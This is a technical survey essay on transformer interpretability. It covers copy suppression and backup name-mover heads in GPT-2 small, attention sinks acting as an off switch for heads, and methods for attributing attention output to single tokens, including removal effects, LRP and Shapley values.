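McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that head 10.7 has a useful role in ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, because they tend to copy words from the context. Head 10.7 then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". They call this copy suppression. When they removed everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. In the name task, the copied word is the right answer, so copy suppression lowers the right answer's logit.

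The negative name movers also make the name movers' importance harder to measure. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages from prompts with unrelated names, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had contributed little before now copied the right name, and they named eight of these heads backup name movers. Head 10.7 even began to favour the right name.

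McDougall and colleagues traced this compensation to what earlier heads write into the later heads' queries. When the name movers predict "Mary", the backup heads attend less to "Mary" and the negative heads attend more. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads copy more of "Mary" and the negative heads subtract less. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. It is less clear exactly what the backup heads respond to, since for most of them, removing the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts "Mary" made little difference.

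Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that backup heads are active all along, although the word "backup" suggests that they switch on only after a failure. Instead of deleting name movers 9.6 and 9.9, they gradually changed the heads' outputs from those for the right name to those for the other name. Of the ten circuit heads in later layers, seven responded roughly in a straight line, with no sign of a threshold at which they switched on. All seven pushed against the name movers.

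Head 10.7 had the largest response, seven times the next largest. The strength of a head's response correlated with how closely its query weights matched what the name movers write (0.82), but not with how closely its key or value weights did. Ten heads in one model is a small sample, but the result agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that the name movers' output acts through the queries.

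### How well the circuit holds up

The 26 heads reproduce most of the behaviour, since the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues knocked out everything outside it. But a targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. The gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit leaves out something that the model can use. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that scores like this 87% depend heavily on how one removes the rest of the model. It also points out that Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing whole heads.

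Wang and colleagues found that the model still prefers "Mary" in 77% of prompts where both names occur twice, for example when an extra sentence about Mary comes between the opening and the clause in which John gives something away. A recipe that drops every repeated name would leave no name to choose in these prompts.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested similar prompts in which both names appear twice. The model's logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12, but the circuit on its own scored 2.72, even though a circuit shouldn't outperform the model it explains. They traced this to the test, which cuts every route into the duplicate-token and induction heads except the one from the second "John". The circuit can then suppress only "John", which is always the right name to suppress. In the full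 model, S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary". The inhibition therefore also depends on competition for attention, because any weight that head 8.6 gives to the second "Mary" reduces the weight available for "John".

Nainani and colleagues searched for a new circuit on these prompts and found all the same heads, with extra connections from the additional words. I think this is stronger evidence for the heads' roles than for the three-step recipe.

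*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that a fast method for finding circuits gives the S-inhibition heads low scores and can leave some of them out. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a more general reason to distrust scores for single heads. One can score a head by corrupting it while the rest of the model runs normally, or by restoring it while the rest runs on an altered prompt. The two scores differ by an interaction term, which measures how much the head's effect depends on the other heads.

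S-inhibition head 8.6 had a positive interaction, meaning that it has a larger effect when the rest of the model is working normally. This makes sense because the head works through a query, which has an effect only through the keys it is compared with and the values that the name mover then copies. The backup heads had negative interactions and looked unimportant while the name movers were intact.

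Other models solve the task with different sets of heads. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. All six were 98.9–99.8% accurate. The paper looks for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when copied from another prompt, usually change the answer to match that prompt. This set has three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models.

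GPT-2 small can prefer "Mary" to "John" and still not write "Mary". Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, counted a prompt as correct only if the model's own continuation began with the right name. By this stricter measure, the model got 79.7% of 300 prompts right. Most of the failures were on prompts where the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the other 255.

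## Attention sinks as an off switch for a head

The name mover heads in GPT-2 small copy names, but at most positions in ordinary text there is no name to copy. Their attention weights still sum to one, however low the scores are. If all the scores are about equal, a head adds the average of all its value vectors to the residual stream, whether or not that is useful to later layers.

A head can avoid this by giving a high score to a token whose value vector is close to zero. That token takes nearly all the attention weight, so the head's output is also close to zero. Such a token is called an attention sink. It is usually the first token, which in many models is a special beginning-of-text marker.

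### How a sink scales down every other token

Suppose a head can attend to twenty irrelevant tokens that each score 0, plus a sink that scores 6 and has a value vector of zero. The twenty exponentials add up to 20 and the sink's exponential is 403, so each irrelevant token's weight is 0.0024 instead of the 0.05 it would have without the sink. This scales all twenty contributions by 0.047, which scales the head's output by the same factor.

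If $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials for all the other tokens and $b$ is the sink's score, the factor is

$$g = \frac{Z}{Z + e^{b}} = \sigma(\log Z - b),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), which tests a learned sink in retrieval from about a million tokens, proves this identity and points out that the ranking of the other tokens doesn't change. The sink therefore acts as a switch on the whole head. The head is mostly off while $\log Z$ is below $b$, and one token with a high enough score turns it on.

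The table shows how much of the head's output remains when all twenty tokens are irrelevant, and how much weight a relevant token gets if we add one that scores 10.

| Sink's score | Output remaining with only irrelevant tokens | Weight on the relevant token |
|---|---|---|
| No sink | 100% | 0.999 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.998 |
| 6 | 4.7% | 0.981 |
| 9 | 0.25% | 0.731 |

A higher sink score turns the head off more completely, but it eventually takes weight from tokens the head should attend to. How well the switch works also depends on the length of the text. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens instead of twenty, a sink that scores 6 leaves 71% of the output, because the extra tokens dilute the sink's weight too.

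A sink can switch off a head only if the sink's value vector is small. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) proved a bound on its length in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. If a sink gets 95% of the attention and the head writes exactly nothing, the sink's value vector can be at most about 5% as long as the longest value vector.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that behaves this way. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text marker. Of the value vectors they plotted, the marker's was the shortest and the apostrophe's was the longest. Other researchers found a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on code and attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. This is roughly the reverse of Shlegeris's hypothetical head, which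 Python keywords turn off.

### Deleting the first tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run language models on endless text. The obvious way to save memory, keeping only the keys and values of the most recent tokens, failed as soon as the first tokens dropped out.

"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" reports the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. It was 5,158 when the model kept only the 1,024 most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

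According to Xiao and colleagues, removing the first tokens removes a large part of the softmax denominator. In the example above, deleting the sink multiplies every other token's weight by 21, so a head that should be off writes at full strength. They suggested that sinks form at the start because every later token can attend to the first tokens.

This experiment shows that trained models depend on their sinks. Testing whether normalization causes sinks to form requires training models without it.

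### Training models without the denominator

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a series of Llama-style models with about 60 million non-embedding parameters on 5 billion tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token was above 0.3. With ordinary softmax attention, 18.2% of heads had one.

Gu and colleagues then replaced the exponential with a sigmoid and trained two models, one that divided each sigmoid by their sum and one that did not. The first had sinks in 30.2% of its heads and the second in 0.4%. (The second model's weights don't add up to one, so they were divided by their sum only when measuring sinks.) This comparison is a good control because the two models differ only in the denominator. The validation loss was 3.74 with the division and 3.70 without it, against 3.73 for softmax. In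 models with a billion parameters, going from softmax to unnormalized sigmoid attention reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45.1% to 2.5%, and the loss rose slightly from 3.07 to 3.10.

How much removing the denominator hurts performance seems to depend on the rest of the design. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) compares billion-parameter models on a set of benchmarks. With one method of encoding positions, the sigmoid model averaged 49.5 and the softmax model averaged 49.4. With rotary position embeddings, which many current models use, the softmax model averaged 50.6, while the sigmoid model averaged 48.3 or 46.0, depending on whether it had an added bias.

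Ran-Milo's *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that sinks are unavoidable for one task, in which a model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that does this with a small enough error must, with high probability, put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position without the trigger.

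The argument is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the model gives some noticeable weight to content tokens at a position where it should write zero.
2. It has to write zero after short texts as well as long ones, so it can't rely on the content tokens' contributions to cancel. Their value vectors must be close to zero.
3. At the trigger, the model has to report the average of tokens like these, which it can't do if their value vectors are close to zero.

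The first token has no content to pass on, so its value vector can be zero without causing this problem. For multi-layer models, Ran-Milo proved the weaker result that at least one layer must have a sink at some position.

Attention that replaces the softmax with a ReLU, which keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero, can do the task perfectly with no weight on the first token. Ran-Milo also notes that the one-layer proof relies on the softmax weights adding up to at least some fixed amount, and on a form of competition in which adding a token never raises another token's weight.

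### Giving heads another way to turn off

If sinks exist because heads need an off switch, a model with a built-in switch shouldn't need them, even if it keeps the softmax. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested gates, which multiply part of a head's computation by learned numbers between 0 and 1. The main models had 15 billion parameters, with about 2.5 billion active for each token. Without a gate, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average.

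| Gate | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| On each head's output, computed from the destination token | 4.8% |
| The same, but unable to go below one half | 45.1% |
| The same as the second row, but shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| On each value vector, computed from the source token | 29.7% |
| On each head's output, but the same for every input | 36.4% |

The gate that nearly eliminated sinks can turn off a single head at a single destination token. The other gates each lack part of this ability. A gate on the value vectors, for example, can't depend on whether the head is useful at the destination token. The gate that nearly eliminated sinks also improved the model's text prediction, lowering perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76, although Qiu and colleagues attribute part of that gain to the extra nonlinearity.

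OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which have publicly available weights, build the switch into the denominator. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned bias there that lets it pay no attention to any token. The attention weight becomes

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

which is what a sink with a score of $b$ and a value vector of zero would give. The weights on real tokens now add up to less than one, and a head can turn off by lowering all its scores.

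An earlier proposal fixed the extra term at 1. Xiao and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters this way and found that the model still relied on its first tokens. Keeping one of those tokens along with the recent text gave a perplexity of 19.9, and keeping four gave 18.0. A model trained with a learned sink token at the start of every text reached 18.0 with only that token and the recent text.

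Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained matched models with and without the learned term. At 350 million parameters, the ordinary model put 11% of its attention on the first token, whose value vector was about a third as long as those of later tokens. In the model with the learned term, that term took 53% of the attention, and the first token got 0.7% and had a value vector of normal length. The learned term lowered the loss by only 0.005 to 0.019 on average across four model sizes, and the gain at the largest size varied too much between runs to be reliable. Ordinary models seem to get most of the same benefit from the sinks they form themselves.

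Wang also measured the smaller gpt-oss model, which has 20 billion parameters. In the half of its layers that can attend only to nearby tokens, the learned term took 48% of the attention. In the twelve layers that can attend to the whole text, it took 34%, but six of them still put 9–17% on the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) also reports first-token sinks in this model's middle layers, and suggests they occur because the learned term has no value vector, so a head can't use it to write a fixed bias into the residual stream. Wang's measurements fit this explanation. In those six layers, the first token's value vector was longer than average, so the heads were reading something from the token rather than using it as an off switch.

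### Other accounts of what sinks are for

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. Sinks slow this down by keeping many heads inactive. In their experiments on Gemma 7B, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", had a much larger effect on the other tokens' vectors without the beginning-of-text marker.

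That test is hard to interpret, because removing a marker that was always present in training can damage a model in other ways. In one of their own small models, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Their comparisons between intact models avoid this problem. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads put an average weight above 0.8 on the first token at 8 billion parameters, compared with 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. But Gu and colleagues found a clear trend with size in only one of the five model families they compared.

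Barbero and colleagues also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent with 128-token texts and much more common with longer ones. Over-mixing predicts this, but dilution could also explain it, since a sink needs a higher score to outweigh 2,000 tokens than to outweigh 128.

Over-mixing is compatible with the off-switch account and gives a reason why so many heads should be off. Preventing it doesn't strictly require sinks, though, because a head in which each token attends only to itself doesn't mix anything either. Súkeník and Lampert (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, compare what a model needs to represent each pattern and use this to explain why trained models favour sinks.

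Gu and colleagues describe the sink as a fixed key bias that stores surplus attention without contributing to the output. They gave every head an extra learned key with a value vector fixed at zero. About 73% of heads then had a sink on this key, and none had one on the first token. When they fixed the extra value vector at a large length, the sinks largely moved back to the first token. This is strong evidence that sinks act as an off switch, because the heads used the extra key mainly when attending to it added little to their output.

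Some sinks do add something to the head's output. Fesser and colleagues studied transformers that process images and found two kinds of sink in the same model. Sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. Many in the deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector at every position, which the paper calls broadcasting. Setting a sink's value vector to zero made little difference for the first kind but disrupted the second. Adding gates removed the first kind and increased the second.

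In a third account, sinks are partly a by-product of architecture and training. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how sinks form in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers write extreme values into a few components of the first token's vector. The normalization before each later layer then turns that vector into nearly the same one for every text, which gives the heads a stable key to attend to. Sun and colleagues could suppress the extreme values without losing the sinks, and found that removing either the extreme values or the sinks does not necessarily make the model worse at predicting text.

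Training settings also affect how many heads have sinks. When Gu and colleagues raised weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, from 0 to 0.5, the share of heads with sinks rose from 15% to 41% while the loss got slightly worse. So a model can have more sinks than it needs. The by-product account explains which token becomes the sink and how many heads use it better than it explains why heads need a sink at all. Sun and colleagues themselves found that a gate computed from the current token eliminates sinks, and they regard a sink as an implicit gate.

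### Reading an attention map with a sink in it

An attention map shows the weight for each pair of source and destination tokens, and a sink appears as a bright stripe. A token elsewhere in the map can have a small weight because the sink enlarged the softmax denominator, though people often take the small weight to mean that the token is irrelevant to the head. In the first example, each ordinary token's weight fell from 0.05 to 0.0024 with no change in its own score.

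The ratios between the ordinary tokens' weights are a better guide to how the head scored them, since the sink's score doesn't affect those ratios. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the remaining weights makes the ratios easier to see, but it also makes a head that is almost off look fully active. Leaving out only the first token may not be enough. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examines 11 model families and finds weaker sinks on other tokens, mainly starting in the middle layers. In gpt-oss, the learned term isn't a token, and a widely used implementation drops it from the weights it returns. The only trace of it in the map is that each destination token's weights add up to less than one.

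The stripe is also ambiguous, because an off switch and a broadcasting sink can have the same attention weights. The lengths of the value vectors help distinguish them.

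## Splitting a head's output into contributions from single tokens

An attention map shows how much attention a token gets, but not what the head reads from it. So researchers often multiply each token's attention weight by its value vector and treat the product, $a_j v_j$, as that token's contribution to the head's output.

These contributions always add up to the output $z$ because the head computes $z$ by adding them. The output matrix preserves this split, since multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. So, except for constant biases, we can split everything a layer's attention heads write at a position into one contribution from each pair of head and source token.

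The contributions of single tokens add up exactly to the head's output. But it is a mistake to read token $j$'s contribution as the difference it made to that output, because without token $j$ the attention weights on the other tokens would have been different too.

### The effect of removing a token

Suppose we remove token $j$ before the softmax, so that the remaining weights again add up to one. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, work out the new output $z'$ in three steps:

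1. The denominator loses $e^{s_j}$, which equals $a_j Z$, so it falls from $Z$ to $(1-a_j)Z$.
2. The other exponentials stay the same, so each remaining weight rises from $a_i$ to $a_i/(1-a_j)$.
3. The new output is therefore the old one without token $j$'s term, scaled up by the same factor:

$$z' = \frac{z - a_j v_j}{1-a_j}.$$

Multiplying out and rearranging gives the difference that token $j$ made:

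$$z - z' = a_j(v_j - z') = a_j v_j - a_j z'.$$

The first term is the usual contribution. The second is what the other tokens would have added to the output with the weight they lost to token $j$. The usual contribution omits the second term because the other weights are treated as constants.

While generating text, a language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache, and many methods save memory by deleting entries from it. For this purpose, Goel and colleagues score each token by the length of $z - z'$, which they write as $\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\lVert v_j - z\rVert$. With this formula, one can compute the effect of removing any token using only a single normal run.

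In many current models, several heads share the same keys and values, so deleting a cache entry removes the token from all of those heads. *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) shows that the resulting change in the residual stream is the sum of the heads' separate changes, each multiplied by that head's output matrix. Adding up the lengths of these terms gives an upper limit on the length of the total change, because the terms can partly cancel.

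The formula also works for a group of tokens, with the group's total weight in place of $a_j$ and the weighted average of its value vectors in place of $v_j$. *DropKV* (2026) includes a lemma for this case, and *MomentKV* (2026) similarly splits a head's output into a part from the tokens that stay in the cache and a part from those that leave it. The effects of removing each token alone generally don't add up to the effect of removing the whole group.

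The gradient with respect to token $j$'s score is $a_j(v_j - z)$, which has the current output $z$ where the removal effect has $z'$. Since $v_j - z = (1-a_j)(v_j - z')$, the gradient equals the removal effect multiplied by $1-a_j$. The two differ by only 2% for a token with a weight of 0.02, but for a token with a weight of 0.95, the gradient is a twentieth of the removal effect. This is a problem for attribution patching and other methods that estimate the effects of interventions from gradients.

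The source tokens' contributions add up to the head's output $z$, but their gradients add up to zero because raising every score by the same amount leaves the output unchanged.

### A token with no contribution and a large effect

In this example, a head has two-dimensional value vectors and three source tokens. Their scores are 2.77, 1.10 and 0, so their exponentials are 16, 3 and 1 and the denominator is 20. Token A, which has the highest score, has a value vector of zero.

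| Token | Weight | Value vector | Contribution | Difference it made | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−2.40, −0.80) | (−0.48, −0.16) |
| B | 0.15 | (4, 0) | (0.60, 0) | (0.60, −0.04) | (0.51, −0.03) |
| C | 0.05 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.20) | (−0.03, 0.20) | (−0.03, 0.19) |

The output is (0.6, 0.2). Without token A, B and C would get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the output would be (3, 1), five times as long. Token A therefore affects the output more than B or C does, even though its contribution is the smallest of the three.

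For B and C, the contribution is close to the difference the token made. The missing term is $-a_j z'$, and $z'$ is small here because A still takes most of the attention when either token is removed. The standard split therefore works fairly well for ordinary tokens in a head with a strong attention sink, but badly for the sink itself.

Removing tokens one at a time can also be misleading. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two tokens that both have a value vector of (4, 0). Each contributes (2, 0), but removing either one leaves the output at (4, 0), because the other token's weight rises from 0.5 to 1. Judging by single removals, neither token would seem to matter, though together they supply the whole output.

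Attention sinks in trained models resemble token A. Zeroing the value vectors of one kind of sink made little difference in Fesser and colleagues' image transformers, but deleting the first tokens ruined Llama-2-13B's predictions in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. The formula explains both results. Zeroing removes only $a_j v_j$, which is already close to zero, while deletion also removes the sink's exponential from the denominator.

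Many methods for shrinking the cache have a special rule to protect the first tokens. Go and Park didn't need one because they rank tokens by the effect of removing them. The sink usually ranks high on this measure because its weight is large. Ranking by the length of $a_j v_j$ would put such a sink near the bottom.

### What each attribution method asks

An attribution method assigns each token a number or vector meant to show its contribution to a model's output. Different methods treat the shared denominator differently, so they measure different things.

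Norm-based analysis measures the length of each token's value vector after it is multiplied by the attention weight and the output matrix. *GlobEnc* (2022) credits the method to Kobayashi and colleagues and presents it as an improvement on reading attention weights alone. The length shows the size of the vector the head moved from each token, so token A gets zero. It doesn't show whether the vectors from two tokens reinforce each other or cancel out.

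Value zeroing sets a token's value vector to zero and leaves the attention weights unchanged, so a single head's output changes by exactly the token's contribution. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is not the same as removing the token, because its key still counts in the denominator. The paper's own method multiplies each token's exponential by a learned, non-negative gate, which is the same as adding the gate's logarithm to the score. As the gate approaches zero, the score approaches minus infinity and the token's weight shifts to the other tokens. Masking a token also sets its score to minus infinity, so it gives the output the head would have produced without the token.

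Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a model output, such as a logit, and works backwards, dividing it among the inputs of each layer in turn. In a linear layer, each input gets a share proportional to what it added to the sum, so the total stays the same. Ali and colleagues' version of LRP for transformers treats attention weights as constants. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that ALTI-Logit, another method that divides up a logit, also treats them as constants. Both methods trace where the content came from, and token A again gets nothing.

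AttnLRP, a later variant, does send relevance through the softmax. Wherever the model multiplies a weight by a value, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, give the rule that then takes the weights' relevance back to the scores:

$$R(s_i) = s_i\Big(R(a_i) - a_i \sum_k R(a_k)\Big).$$

The bracketed term makes tokens compete, because it is positive only if a token's weight has more relevance than its share of the attention would give it. Suppose later layers add up the two numbers in the example's output, for a total relevance of 0.8. Half of this goes to the attention weights, with 0 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. A's attention weight is also 0.8, so its score gets 2.77 × (0 − 0.8 × 0.4), or −0.89. This is split equally between the query and A's key, which leaves A with −0.44. At least the sign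 is right, because A does make the output smaller.

The size is harder to defend because the rule multiplies the bracket by the score itself, and a score of zero has no special meaning in a softmax. If we subtract 2.77 from all three scores, the head behaves exactly as before, but A's score and relevance are now zero. Arras and colleagues also note that this step does not preserve the total relevance. They justify this on the grounds that a softmax gives nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the relevance belongs to a built-in bias.

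Contextual decomposition splits every vector in a network into a part $\beta$ that comes from a chosen word or phrase and a part $\gamma$ that comes from everything else. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues, 2021) extended it to attention. Its rule assigns the phrase $\mathrm{softmax}(\beta)$, the weights that would result if only the phrase affected the scores, and assigns the remainder of the true weights to everything else. Even if the phrase had no effect on any score, $\mathrm{softmax}(\beta)$ would still be a uniform distribution, and the rule would attribute all of it to the phrase.

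Shapley values, which come from game theory, give each of the two identical tokens (2, 0), half of what they supply together. A token's Shapley value is the average change in the head's output when that token is added, taken over every order in which the source tokens could be added one at a time. In the three-token example, assuming that a head with no tokens writes zero, A gets (−1.36, −0.89), B gets (2.14, −0.51) and C gets (−0.18, 1.61). These add up to the actual output, (0.6, 0.2). Shapley values also account for competition, but the number of subsets to test doubles with every extra token. Kersten and colleagues describe contextual decomposition as a way to approximate them with less computation.

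The last column of this table gives the verdict on token A when later layers add up the two output numbers.

| Method | Question it answers | Token A |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based analysis | How long a vector did the head move from this token? | 0 |
| Value zeroing | What if the head had attended to this token but read nothing from it? | 0 |
| LRP with constant weights | How much of the final number came through this token's values? | 0 |
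| AttnLRP | How much came through its values and score, judged by slopes at the current scores? | −0.44, but changes if all scores shift |
| Contextual decomposition | What would the weights be if only this token affected the scores? | Depends on how it credits interactions |
| Shapley values | What is this token's average effect over all orders of adding tokens? | −2.26 |
| Masking and renormalizing | What if this token had not been there? | −3.20 |

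### Comparing the methods with actual removal

Unlike LRP with constant weights, AttnLRP is meant to account for the softmax, so it might better predict the effect of removing a token. You et al. tested this on BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018, which they trained to classify film reviews from two datasets, SST (single sentences) and IMDB (whole reviews). They masked one token at a time, recorded how the model's output changed, and correlated these changes with each method's scores.

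They also removed tokens cumulatively. If a method ranks tokens well, the prediction should degrade quickly when they remove the highest-ranked tokens first and slowly when they remove the lowest-ranked first. The gap between the two results measures how well the method separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

| Method | Correlation with single removals, SST | Same, IMDB | Gap, SST | Gap, IMDB |
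|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| LRP with constant weights | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

(Attention rollout multiplies attention maps across layers and ignores value vectors. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one.)

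On SST, LRP with constant attention weights matched the effects of removing single tokens much better than AttnLRP did, even though masking a token changes every other token's weight. You and colleagues attribute the gap to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on slopes at the current scores. These slopes are a poor guide to the effect of removing a token entirely. When they switched off the softmax rule in only some layers, the largest improvements came from the middle and later layers. It seems that ignoring the competition between tokens can give more accurate contributions than approximating it poorly.

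You et al. found a second fault in AttnLRP, unrelated to the softmax. AttnLRP halves the relevance at every multiplication, so its result depends on the order of the multiplications. With inputs of 2, 3 and 4, computing (2 × 3) × 4 gives them relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while 2 × (3 × 4) gives 12, 6 and 6. You et al. built two networks without a softmax that shared the same weights and computed the same function in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79.

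LRP with constant weights is still not a good predictor. A correlation of 0.52 leaves nearly three quarters of the variance unexplained, and on IMDB the two variants were about equally poor. Masking a word is also an imperfect reference, because it gives the model an input unlike those it saw in training.

The gap column gives another reason for caution. On IMDB, ranking tokens by single removals produced a gap of 3.14, less than half the gap for either kind of LRP. The example of the two identical tokens suggests a reason: a long review often makes the same point several times, so removing any one of the words may do little, while removing all of them changes the prediction. You et al. similarly suggest that longer texts have more correlated words. A method's ranking can therefore differ from the single-removal ranking and still be better at finding which tokens matter together.

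Methods for shrinking the KV cache provide a more practical test because they actually remove tokens. Goel and colleagues combined their score with three existing methods that ranked tokens by attention weight alone, and report that it always improved accuracy on downstream tasks. One of the methods, H2O, improved by more than 30% on LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs. A version of the score that needs less computation, because it replaces the head's output $z$ with the plain average of the value vectors, worked almost as well. So accounting for the values seems to matter more than getting $z$ exactly right.

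Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, also use the removal effect but found a smaller benefit from it. They observe that a token matters only if it gets some attention and its value differs from the current output. Most of their gain came from letting the model write a short trial answer and judging tokens by the queries from that answer, rather than by those at the end of the prompt. With room for 128 tokens, this raised the average LongBench score of Mistral-7B from 35.87 to 39.81, while the removal formula made only a minor difference. The formula is exact for one query at one head, but a token that gets almost no attention from that query may be important for a later one.

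The formula also doesn't account for information the model can recover from other tokens. Gu, Yang and colleagues note that later tokens' keys and values may already contain information from an earlier token, so that deleting the earlier one does little harm. They trained the gates described above to learn which cache entries a small Qwen model could do without. With the usual training loss, the gates ended up nearly equal for every token, because equal gates cancel in the denominator and leave the original model unchanged. The resulting ranking was useless, and the model's score on RULER, a long-context benchmark, fell from 70.01 with the full cache to 4.33 after it deleted three quarters of the entries.

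They then fixed the gates at 1 for the first tokens and the most recent ones, and made the gates of the remaining tokens share a small total. Equal gates no longer reproduced the original model, so training had to rank the tokens. The score rose to 44.86. Training the gates to match the full model's predictions, and giving more of the cache to heads with widely spread attention, raised it to 67.60.

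### In defence of frozen weights

Methods that freeze the attention weights show what a head moved, but not why it attended where it did. For many purposes, that is enough. When a name mover head in GPT-2 small copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence, the weighted value vectors correctly trace the name to the token "Mary". The S-inhibition heads explain why that token got so much attention, but an account of what the name mover copied need not include them.

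*Explain and Improve* (2020), which applies LRP to image-captioning models, makes an early version of this argument. It holds that attention mainly weights the features, so relevance should go to the features and not to the computation that produced the weights.

Frozen contributions are also easier to interpret than removal effects, though both are valid. A frozen contribution measures what a token supplied and depends only on that token's weight and value vector. The removal effect also depends on $z'$, so a token with the same weight and value vector can have a large effect in one text and none in another, depending on what the other tokens would have contributed in its place.

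A small contribution doesn't prove that a token is unimportant. Token A contributes nothing, yet removing it multiplies the output by five. A full explanation needs a second step to work out how each token got its weight. Attribution graphs, which trace a model's answer back through its internal features, also need this step because they freeze the attention weights.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of this second step. To explain one attention weight, it splits the scores into parts from different components of the model, then raises all the scores from zero to their actual values in 64 small steps. At each step, a component gets credit for what it adds to the target token's score, minus the average of what it adds to all the tokens' scores, weighted by their attention at that step. A component therefore gets no credit for raising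 every score equally, but it does get credit for lowering only a competitor's score, which is how the S-inhibition heads seem to work.

### Heads whose denominators barely change

The output of some heads can be predicted well even if the denominator is treated as a constant. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) studies six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that spread their attention over many earlier tokens and depend only weakly on which tokens those are.

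First-layer heads are easy to analyse because their inputs are just a token vector plus a position vector. Gibson splits each score into a part from the position and a part from the token, which turns the exponential into a product:

$$a_i = \frac{p_i\,c_i}{\sum_j p_j\,c_j}.$$

The numbers $p_i$, which Gibson calls the positional kernel, add up to one and are the weights the head would give if every token were the same. The factor $c_i$ depends on the token at position $i$. The split is approximate because layer normalization mixes position and content, but the approximation typically moves only about 5% of the attention to the wrong tokens.

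Written this way, the denominator is a weighted average of the factors $c_j$, so it varies less than the individual factors do when it averages over many tokens. Leaving aside the current token, which is fixed, if the tokens were independent draws from the same distribution, the denominator's variance would be that of a single factor times $\sum_j p_j^2$. This sum is $1/m$ for a head that spreads its kernel evenly over $m$ tokens.

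For example, if the factors average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the denominator has a standard deviation of 0.22 for a kernel spread over 5 tokens and 0.07 for one spread over 50. Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only the variance, gives at most a 12.5% chance that the second denominator is off by 0.2 or more. Gibson also uses Hoeffding's inequality, which can give a much tighter limit if the factors stay within a narrow range.

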